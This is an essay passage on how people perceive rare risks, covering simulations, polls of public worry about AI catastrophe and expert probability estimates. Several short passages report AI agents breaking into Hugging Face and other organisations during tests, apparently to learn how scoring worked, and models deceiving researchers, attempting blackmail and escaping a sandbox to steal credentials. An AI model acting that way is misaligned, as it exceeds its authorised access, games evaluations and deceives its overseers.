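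Even when a simulation changes a choice, the change may not last. In *How persistent are the effects of experience sampling on investor behavior?*, Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2019) let people adjust their investments over multiple trading days. They concluded in an earlier version (2017) that simulations seem to change how people see a risk in the short term, but not how they invest over longer periods.

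### Doctors who watched a year of treatment

A medical trial did find a difference in behaviour months later. *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* (Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues, 2022) studied 300 German general practitioners and, separately, 300 pain specialists. All of them prescribed strong opioids for chronic pain not caused by cancer, despite little evidence that the drugs help such patients in the long term. Half the doctors saw a fact box, a table of benefits and harms per 100 patients, and the other half saw an interactive simulation.

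Both formats improved the doctors' estimates by about the same amount, though fewer than half the general practitioners in either group could afterwards give the risk of misuse or addiction to within 15% of the correct figure. But nine months later, doctors who had seen the simulation reported prescribing strong opioids to about 2 fewer patients in every 100 than doctors who had seen the fact box. For weak opioids, the difference was about 5 in 100 among general practitioners and 3 in 100 among pain specialists.

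These figures are self-reported, and nearly 30% of the doctors did not take part in the follow-up. The researchers also reminded the doctors what they had said they would prescribe and asked them to adjust that figure, which may have encouraged them to give answers close to it. Both groups answered this way, so the reminder alone would not explain the difference between them.

A more important limitation is that the doctors pressed a play button and watched the benefits and harms change over 12 months of treatment, rather than sampling individual patients. Fewer than 5% ran the simulation more than once or used its filters. The fact box was a static table, so the simulation may have changed prescribing because it showed harms developing over time, in which case an animated chart might have worked as well.

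*Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids* (2021), a companion trial with 300 German pharmacists, found a similar split between knowledge and behaviour. Pharmacists who saw the fact box estimated the balance of benefits and harms more accurately, but those who saw the simulation changed their counselling more. A simulation can therefore change what people do without improving their grasp of the numbers. This is useful when the evidence already shows which way behaviour should change, as it does for long-term opioids, but its value is doubtful when experts disagree about the risk.

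### Simulating a 1-in-1,000 risk

The 2% crash is much more common than most catastrophes. A simulator that accurately reproduces a 1-in-1,000 risk will show no disaster in most sessions. By the formula for missing a rare event, a person needs 693 draws for an even chance of seeing a disaster at least once, and 4,603 for a 99% chance. Someone who made 130 draws, as Bradbury's students did, would have an 88% chance of seeing no disaster and might well leave feeling safer. For a one-in-a-million risk, an even chance takes 693,147 draws, or about eight days of nonstop drawing at one per second.

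A computer can make the draws for people and show them a tally, but a tally is a description, and frequent tallies made students at Essex take more risk. Each draw can instead cover a longer period. In a flood simulator with a 1% yearly risk, a homeowner must draw 69 single years to have an even chance of seeing a flood. If each draw covers 30 years, three draws give her about a 60% chance. This works well for a danger that recurs at a steady rate, but much less well for one whose risk may change completely within those 30 years.

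People can also sample a moderately rare event and use it to reason about a much rarer one. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, the chance of winning the jackpot is about 1 in 14 million. A dice game could convey those odds. Players first roll one die until they get a six, which usually takes a few rolls. They then roll two dice until both show a six, which has about an even chance of happening within 25 rolls. Finally, someone tells them that the jackpot is less likely than rolling nine sixes at once.

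By then they have felt how much harder it is to roll two sixes than one, but they still have to accept the step from two dice to nine without experiencing it. Luck can also mislead them, since about one player in 12 will roll a double six within three attempts and may decide that it is easy. Four dice could represent a danger of roughly 1 in 1,000, because all four show a six once in 1,296 rolls on average.

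### Rehearsing the disaster

The designer of a simulation can make a rare disaster happen in every run. A flood simulator could put a homeowner in a virtual living room as the water rises. She would learn how quickly the water comes in and what she should have moved upstairs, but not whether to expect a flood in her lifetime.

Experiencing a simulated disaster can affect people more than reading about one. Lejarraga and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who experienced a stock-market crash in an experiment were more likely to stay out of the market than people who read about the same crash, even when both groups had the same wealth. The finding does not show which group judged the market better.

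Rehearsing a disaster may also make it seem more likely. Hertwig and Wulff cite research in which people who imagined an event, such as committing an armed robbery and getting arrested, then judged it more likely. Stating the true odds before the simulation starts might not correct this, because people seem to use probabilities less when an outcome arouses strong feelings. Olschewski and colleagues note this about medicines with harmful side effects.

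Like a film about an epidemic, a crisis exercise teaches people nothing about how often the event occurs. In a pandemic exercise, officials might spend a day responding to an invented outbreak while the organizers feed them news of rising cases and failing supplies. They can still discover that nobody has the authority to close an airport, or that two agencies are counting on the same stock of masks. Those weaknesses are real however likely an outbreak is, and people can fix them without an accurate intuitive sense of its probability.

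A questionnaire at the end of a simulation exercise is a poor test of its effect, because people can change their view of a risk without changing their behavior. A better test would be to check a year later whether the agencies that took part had fixed more of their weaknesses than similar agencies that did not take part. Agencies that volunteer may already be better prepared, so the organizers would ideally choose participants at random.

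### Whose probabilities?

Every simulator uses probabilities that somebody chose. Bradbury and colleagues took theirs from the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the 20 years to August 2011. That period includes the crash of 2008 but not that of 1929. The students did not know which index or years they were sampling. More draws would only have made them more certain about those 20 years.

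Real experience can correct a mistaken warning, as it could for the worker who used a cleaning product 500 times without harm. But 500 safe draws from a simulator are evidence only about its settings. If the designer misjudged the risk, people who sample longer become more confident in the wrong number.

This matters most when experts disagree, as they do about AI. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% and another puts it at 10%, and each builds a simulator in which one draw stands for one possible century. Someone who takes 50 draws from the first simulator has a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophe, compared with 0.5% for someone using the second. The two users would probably leave with opposite impressions, and each might feel they had seen the risk for themselves.

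A designer could represent disagreement among experts by having the computer pick one expert at random at the start of each session and use that expert's estimate throughout. People who ran several sessions would then see how much the results depend on which expert's estimate is used. The designer would still have to decide which experts to include and how often to pick each one.

An exercise about an AI catastrophe leaves even more to its writers. For a pandemic, they can use past outbreaks to decide how fast a virus spreads and how soon hospitals fill up. Nobody has been through an AI catastrophe, so the writers have to decide for themselves how the system behaves, whether anyone notices in time and whether switching it off works. Participants may leave reassured if the shutdown succeeds and alarmed if it fails, even though only one line of the script has changed. Organizers could run the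 exercise with both endings and look for precautions that help in each.

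## What the public thinks and does about AI catastrophe

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released in September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A few months earlier, only 6% of registered voters polled by The Argument, an American online magazine, put AI among their top two issues. The two results are compatible, because someone can worry about a danger and still care more about the price of food.

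Polls on AI catastrophe measure four things: awareness (whether AI comes to mind as a possible cause of catastrophe), how probable people think a catastrophe is, how much it worries them, and what priority they give it or what they would do about it. None of these is a decision weight, because respondents have nothing at stake when they answer.

### Whether AI comes to mind

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of extinction risks, surveys Americans about extinction without mentioning AI. It asks them to list three events, most probable first, "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", and counts anyone who names AI, robots or computers as aware. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

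The participants came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money. The 24% figure represents 72 of 300 people, with a rough 95% interval of 19% to 29%. The rise since 2024 is larger than chance would usually produce, but the group describes its method as rough and reports that some participants did not take every question seriously. The question also depends on how people rank AI against other risks, so someone who has read a great deal about AI risk but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are all more likely to end humanity counts as unaware. The share of Americans who have heard of the danger is therefore probably well above 24%.

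Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 1,452 British adults a similar, open-ended question in the summer of 2024. About 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. When YouGov showed Britons a list of threats in 2023 and let them choose up to three, about 17% chose AI and 38% chose climate change. People picked about two threats from the list, whereas nearly everyone who answered the open-ended question named three. The list should therefore have produced lower percentages, as it did for climate change, but it produced a higher one for AI.

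Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI themselves but find it plausible once they see it on a list, much as the Technion students gave more weight to an outcome once a label mentioned it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. Either way, a pollster who mentions AI will find more concern than one who waits for people to bring it up. This doesn't affect trends measured with the same list. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that only 5% of Britons chose AI in 2016.

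### How likely people say it is

Rethink Priorities had earlier asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%, so people can use the same survey to show that the public is calm or that it is alarmed, depending on which figure they quote.

When a survey question accepts any number from 0 to 100, the most common answer can easily be much lower than the median and the average. Suppose 41 of 100 people answer 1%, and the other 59 have no idea and give numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100. The most common answer is then 1%, the median is 15% and the average is 30%, though hardly anyone thinks the chance is 15%.

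Real respondents don't choose at random, but those who are unsure may give a high number for several reasons. Some may say 50% to mean "I don't know." Random error tends to raise low estimates, as with the Technion students' guesses about the 20-point loss, and the complexity account of inflated estimates also predicts answers too close to the middle of the scale. The Existential Risk Observatory found that many people gave a probability, sometimes a high one, even if they did not see AI as an extinction risk, so it prefers its open question. Some people may sincerely believe that the chance is 15% or more, but we can't tell how many from the median.

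Pollsters can offer phrases instead of numbers, but phrases cause a different problem. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. According to Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, another 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw no risk and the remaining 15% didn't know.

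The first three groups add up to the 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). An editor could just as fairly have reported that 37% saw a significant risk or worse. "Moderate risk", the most popular answer, was also the middle of the five levels of risk, a natural choice for anyone who is unsure. It also has no fixed meaning, so one person may use it for a 1% chance of extinction and another for a 30% chance.

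An older poll shows how readily people agree that something could end humanity. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Presumably few of that 25% live as if they expect an invasion, so some of the 44% probably meant little by their answer too.

How pollsters recruit people can also distort the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) describes an online poll, open to anyone who signed up, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked people it had recruited at random, the figure was 3%. Careless answers distort results most when few people sincerely hold a view, so sign-up panels are particularly unreliable for counting people who are certain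 of extinction.

### How worried people are

The Quinnipiac poll used random telephone calls, which avoids that difficulty. From 24 to 27 September 2026, interviewers asked 1,202 American adults: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned and 25% not so concerned or not concerned at all.

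Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That may be true, but a person can be "very concerned" because extinction would be terrible, because it seems likely, or both. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably give the same answer as someone who puts it at 50%. The phrase "could potentially threaten" is also easy to agree with, because a system could threaten human survival without ending it.

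YouGov asks more specifically how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 Americans were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, YouGov found 43% among 1,989 people. In late 2024, the figure was 36% in a survey of 1,110 people reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Worry on this measure was falling while the share of people who named AI unprompted was rising, which is one reason to treat awareness and worry separately.

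People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked them to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

Catastrophe ranks even lower when people can also name everyday problems. The Bulgarian research centre Trend interviewed 1,002 adults face to face from 12 to 18 October 2026 about their main worries over AI. According to Nova's *76% от българите очакват изкуственият интелект да промени живота и работата им* (2026), 44% named job losses, 24% false information and 15% the loss of human control over important decisions. Some of that 15% may have been thinking of automated loan refusals rather than a catastrophe.

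Reading about extinction raises concern about it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran three online experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that some participants read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about present harms, including biased decisions and job losses.

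Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and they found no sign that it does. Their result also shows that a description can increase worry about a catastrophe nobody has experienced. It can't show whether people were right to worry more about present harms. Some may have good reason to worry more about job losses because they think those are likely and extinction very unlikely, while others may think extinction quite likely but find a lost job easier to picture.

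### What people put first

The Argument's poll comes closest to comparing how likely people think an AI catastrophe is with how highly the same people rank AI as an issue. Of the 3,008 registered voters surveyed from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction possible without ranking AI that high. Some of them may have called extinction likely without much thought. Others may mean it but think politicians can't do anything about it, or expect the danger to arrive long after the next election.

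Support for action looks much stronger when people don't have to rank it against other goals. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. Respondents could call every goal important without giving anything up. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and majorities also gave high importance to the environment and economic growth.

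Support remains wide when poll questions mention a drawback. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause in development and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans would slow AI development but not stop it.

People can support such policies for reasons other than fear of extinction. A pause would also appeal to a truck driver who expects to lose his job. The Existential Risk Observatory found that even some people who had not named AI as a cause of extinction supported far-reaching rules such as a government-ordered pause. Telling a pollster that they support a pause also doesn't require people to give up a product or a pay rise.

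Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to turn concern into action. They work for advocacy and communication organizations and want the public to demand AI regulation, so their paper recommends a campaign strategy as well as reporting evidence. They point out that prominent people have warned about extinction since ChatGPT launched in 2022, yet web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until the press reported suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. In their June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment.

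Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they find it hard to engage with a danger that has no connection to their lives. The third reason is close to the idea that people neglect what they have not experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for this reason, because it affected public opinion although nobody had been through such a war. They reply that the Second World War, with its burned cities in Europe and Asia, was still within living memory. That explanation is weaker for viewers in the United States, most of whom had never lived in a bombed city.

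They also tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the one in each set that was most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that was least likely to. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction did worst overall, but ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

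This method ranks messages against one another, so even the last-place message could persuade some people. Nobody signed anything, and three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. One unpopular message pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme, so the results depended heavily on wording. The search data are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much the public would have searched without the warnings. Over roughly the same years, the share of Americans who named AI as a cause of extinction more than tripled. Trippenbach and colleagues make a reasonable case that extinction is a poor slogan for a mass campaign, but they have much less evidence that warning people about it has no effect.

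### A billion safe users

More than a billion people use AI every week to look things up, draft letters or pass the time, mostly without serious harm. If this experience reassured people about AI in general, frequent users should worry less than people who never use it.

Surveys disagree on whether people who use AI more fear it less. In a Chapman University survey of 1,221 Americans in April 2026, 46% of weekly users feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. But in YouGov's April 2023 survey, 63% of frequent users were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. The two surveys asked about different harms, and their users also differed. People who used AI often in early 2023 had taken it up within months of ChatGPT's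 release and had probably read more about its dangers than most.

Neither survey can show how using AI affects people's worries about it, because people who fear AI may avoid it. Regular use doesn't rule out worry, though. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI in August 2026.

Age might serve as a rough stand-in for AI use, since young people generally take up new technology sooner, but polls differ on which age group is more concerned about AI. An online survey of 1,800 Russians from 3 to 6 November 2026 asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that 59% called the fears justified and 31% called them exaggerated. Among people over 60, 68%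 called them justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. In the American poll by the Associated Press and NORC, by contrast, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

Everyday use also gives people experience with the wrong risk. Someone who has asked a chatbot a thousand questions knows a good deal about how it handles recipes and homework, but almost nothing about a future system that could act for weeks without supervision.

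### News of real incidents

Since the summer of 2026, the public has also read about AI systems that did dangerous things no one had told them to do. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, the Anadolu Agency reported that models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

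Almost everyone outside those companies learned about the break-ins from description rather than experience. As with a near miss, one person may conclude that AI agents are already out of control, while another may conclude that the companies found the problem and dealt with it.

No clean comparison shows how the incidents affected public fear of an AI catastrophe. It would need the same question, put to similar samples just before and just after the news, and no pollster seems to have done this. The nearest comparisons are these:

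| Question | Before the incidents | After the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% more harm (March 2026) | 53% more harm (September 2026) |
| Are you confident that AI will act in the public interest? (Rutgers University) | About 46% confident (late 2024) | 46% confident (August 2026) |
| Are you concerned that AI will end humanity? (YouGov) | 42% of liberals, 45% of conservatives (2023) | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives (September 2026) |

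Only the last question is about catastrophe, and the two polls were taken three years apart. The rise in worry described in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* came entirely from liberals, though conservatives could read the same news about Hugging Face. Party politics may explain more than the news does. In the Rutgers surveys, confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, whose president opposes slowing AI down.

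Attitudes had also begun to worsen before July. Gallup (2026) found in a May survey that Americans had become less positive about AI after two years of growing more positive. By September, the break-ins were no longer the only alarming news. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown just before Politico's poll, while current and former employees of his company were warning that AI could kill everyone. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, so it can't separate the effect of the incidents from that of the warnings.

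Comparing polls that asked different questions can make concern seem to rise sharply. Around March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Quinnipiac's figure in September was 73%, but its question was about AI in particular and about a threat to survival rather than the end of humanity. It is unknown how much of the 32-point difference comes from the wording.

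Quinnipiac's question about daily life gives the best comparison, because the wording stayed the same and only six months passed. The fall from 55% to 53% is well within the margin of error, so the incidents don't seem to have changed how people expect AI to affect their own lives. People could still have become more afraid of a catastrophe, since someone can find a chatbot as useful as before and worry more about what a more powerful system might do.

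## Does the gap show that alarm about AI is too high or too low?

People who think the public is too frightened of AI can appeal to the description–experience gap, and so can people who think it isn't frightened enough. The overreaction argument goes like this:

1. People know about AI catastrophe only from description.
2. AI catastrophe is a rare event.
3. People overweight rare events that they know only from description.
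4. So people are more alarmed about AI catastrophe than its probability warrants.

This argument is a reconstruction, because the closest published version gives a different cause for excessive worry. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) warn that people may worry too much about a superintelligent AI that wipes out humanity. They blame the charisma of Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and do not discuss how people weight probabilities. They think Skynet draws worry away from climate change, much as people care more about Siberian tigers than about endangered mole-rats.

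The neglect argument reaches the opposite conclusion:

1. People have used AI and other new technology for years without a catastrophe.
2. They treat those safe years as experience of the risk of AI catastrophe.
3. People underweight rare events that they know from experience.
4. So people are less alarmed about AI catastrophe than its probability warrants.

This is also a reconstruction, adapted from Weber's explanation of why global warming worried so few people in 2006. Hertwig and Wulff likewise suggest that safe experience helps explain why early climate warnings had little effect.

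The two arguments could be true of different people, such as a film fan who has never used a chatbot and a programmer who uses one all day. They can't both be true of the same person, because the first step of the overreaction argument requires that the person know the risk only from description, while the second step of the neglect argument requires that they treat their use of today's AI as experience of the risk.

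### Does using a chatbot count as experience?

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, and almost everyone learned about the July break-ins from the news. A defender of the overreaction argument can therefore say that people know the danger only from description, however often they use AI. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy spreadsheets may never connect it with the machine in the film.

Some of the people most worried about AI would agree that her safe record is irrelevant. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to human intentions, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He nevertheless thinks the risk from today's models is low. If he is right, today's chatbots would be about equally harmless whether or not later systems turn out deadly. By Bayes' theorem, a billion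 safe conversations would then not change the odds of a later catastrophe.

A safe record for the whole world would tell people more than their own chats can. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of humanity. One advantage is that people can observe the smaller losses, which may be a guide to the larger ones. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be on a dangerous course or a safe one. She gives a disaster that kills at least 50 people by 2035 a probability of 80% on the dangerous course and 20% on the safe one. If no such disaster happens by 2035, she should lower her probability of the dangerous course from 50% to 20%.

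The neglect argument is only that people treat safe use of AI as evidence of its safety, so showing that this evidence is poor doesn't refute the argument. If people do treat it as evidence, their calm is harder to justify, because the record of safe use is irrelevant. But the experiments don't show that they do. Participants sampled a gamble and then decided whether to take that same gamble, not a much more dangerous one. Surveys comparing AI users with non-users have produced conflicting results.

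If heavy users are calmer, a simpler explanation could be that they value what AI does for them. Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, notes that people who value a technology's benefits tend to judge its risks to be low, and gives AI takeover as an example. A programmer who depends on a chatbot may not want to think about where the technology leads. That would make her calm after a week of use, long before she had used it for many months without harm.

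People give recent events more weight than older ones, so the neglect argument also implies that alarm will be too high just after an incident. If people count the break-ins at Hugging Face as experience of the danger, their alarm could be too high in the following months even if it is too low in most years.

### How rare do experts think it is?

Many estimates of AI catastrophe fall within the 20% that laboratory studies count as rare, but a substantial minority are above it.

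The research group AI Impacts ran the largest recent survey, which questioned AI researchers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10%, and that the average was 18.3%. In the 2023 round the median was 5% and the average 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In 2024, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, as Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* So at least a quarter of them did not think the catastrophe was rare, even by the generous definition used in laboratory studies.

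The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest forecasts by a panel of experts, from a survey in May and June 2026. The survey asked for the chance that, within a five-year period, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive. The experts answered once assuming that AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and once assuming that by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

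An older set of figures comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament whose results were published in 2023. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similar loss of power, no deadline | 10% |
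| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 (Harford) | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Below 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (The Irish Times) | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

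The tournament's AI specialists gave 12% and the superforecasters gave 2.1%. That difference is about as wide as the one between the 2026 survey's estimates for rapid and slow progress, so some of the disagreement may be about how fast AI will improve. The 2026 experts gave much lower figures for the risk by 2030, 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

Some people in the industry give far higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

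Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, reports that 272 experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 types of AI risk. But the definition of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction.

### What the weighting curve predicts

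Suppose someone accepts one of these estimates. Prospect theory's curve for losses shows how much the overreaction argument could then explain:

| Accepted probability | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 29% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |

The curve predicts only mild overweighting for someone who accepts the median researcher's estimate, hardly any for someone whose estimate is 25%, and slight underweighting for someone who agrees with Irving. If these people are too alarmed, the main reason must be overestimation, which the gap in choices does not explain.

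The best reply is that ratios don't show how much weight the curve adds. It adds seven percentage points at a probability of 10% but only four at 2%, and those points matter when the loss is enormous. This is correct, but I doubt it changes many decisions. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of human extinction already has reason to support almost any precaution that would work, so acting as if the chance were 17% would give her reason to support few others.

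The argument works no better with people who think the risk is tiny. Sandman argues that people round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible", and the insurance experiments found that many people would pay nothing to avoid a very rare loss. He thinks people struggle to keep in mind that a risk is both terrible and improbable, so they focus on one or the other and either overreact or dismiss the risk, depending on how upsetting it is.

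The overreaction argument is therefore strongest for people who put the risk at a few percent. Many forecasters do, but a figure such as 2% is outside the range where Tversky and Kahneman trusted their formula.

### A probability that nobody can check

Unlike a laboratory gamble, AI catastrophe has no agreed probability. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of AI as Normal Technology, argues that the published numbers do not come from a validated model or method. Their objection is specific to this risk, since they support quantitative forecasting in general and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who considers a 10% probability reasonable, told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

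A number can sound authoritative without having any basis. According to Sandman, the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction in order to discuss how to value future generations. In 2016 a think tank repeated the figure as if it were an estimate. *The Atlantic* then reported that its readers were over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a road accident. The think tank and the magazine later published corrections.

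Repetition can make a number more convincing too. Hertwig and Wulff cite research in which people became more confident in a claim after hearing it repeatedly, whether or not it was true. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models from 33 developers the question from the survey of AI researchers. The models' answers probably repeat the published polls. Someone who reads about the survey and then asks a chatbot may think that two independent sources agree.

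When people have no trusted number, their answers can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. Replying to a comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a member of the institute's staff wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it had probably affected the tournament's participants less, since the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The public survey could be quoted in support of either the overreaction argument or the neglect argument, depending on which estimate is chosen.

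The experiments may not apply to AI catastrophe. Research on the gap does not let us predict how people will respond to a risk when they have neither experienced it nor been told its probabilities. AI catastrophe is close to such a case, because people have detailed descriptions of what might happen but only conflicting guesses about how likely it is.

Someone defending the neglect argument can reply that people who sample from blank buttons don't know the probabilities either, yet still choose as if they neglect rare events. Someone defending the overreaction argument can cite the insurance experiments with ambiguous odds, in which fewer people ignored the risk and the others offered more. These replies make it plausible that people respond to an uncertain risk in these ways, but they don't show that the response is too strong or too weak. The experimenters could judge that because they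 had set the odds themselves, or at least knew the range.

### Do experts escape the problem?

If experts judged the risk correctly, their estimates could serve as the missing probability. But AI researchers haven't lived through an AI catastrophe either, and they read many of the same descriptions as everyone else.

AI researchers see more than the public does of what might lead up to a catastrophe. Financial Express describes tests at Anthropic in which models deceived researchers or attempted blackmail in simulations. In another test, a model broke out of a simulated sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to finish its task. Weber gave three reasons why climate scientists worry more than the public does: they watch the effects of warming in places such as the Arctic, they have better data, and they are trained to rely on analysis more than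 on feelings.

The comparison with climate scientists is imperfect. Melting ice is an early part of the harm that climate scientists predict, whereas a model that attempts blackmail in a simulation has harmed nobody, and researchers set up the test to see what it would do. What an expert sees also depends on her job, so even a large sample is not representative. Someone paid to find dangerous behaviour will see a lot of it, while an engineer who maintains a customer-service chatbot may see a million dull conversations.

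More experience can therefore make experts either less or more worried than other people. The doctor who had given thousands of vaccinations was calmer than the parent, but Weber's climate scientists were more worried than the public.

Experts who have seen much the same evidence also disagree about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists risk estimates from below 0.01%, by the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At least one of these must be far off, so expertise doesn't reliably prevent very large errors.

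Expert surveys can also be skewed by who answers. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations in its latest round, and about 10% of the recipients replied. The survey team thinks it heard from too few people at the leading AI companies, because it found its sample through academic publications and those companies now publish less. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 round. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction. The published median is too high if others like him stayed away, though it could be too low if company insiders are more worried than academics.

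This can matter a lot in extreme cases. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience a version of the same question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

If we accept the experts' estimates, the public overestimates the chance of extinction and underestimates the chance of smaller disasters, which the experts consider much more likely. Rethink Priorities found a median public estimate of about 15% for extinction by 2100, higher than the researchers' 10% for a broader outcome. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the public gave it a 35% chance, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The extinction comparison is shaky, because guesses by people with no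 idea of the answer can raise a median.

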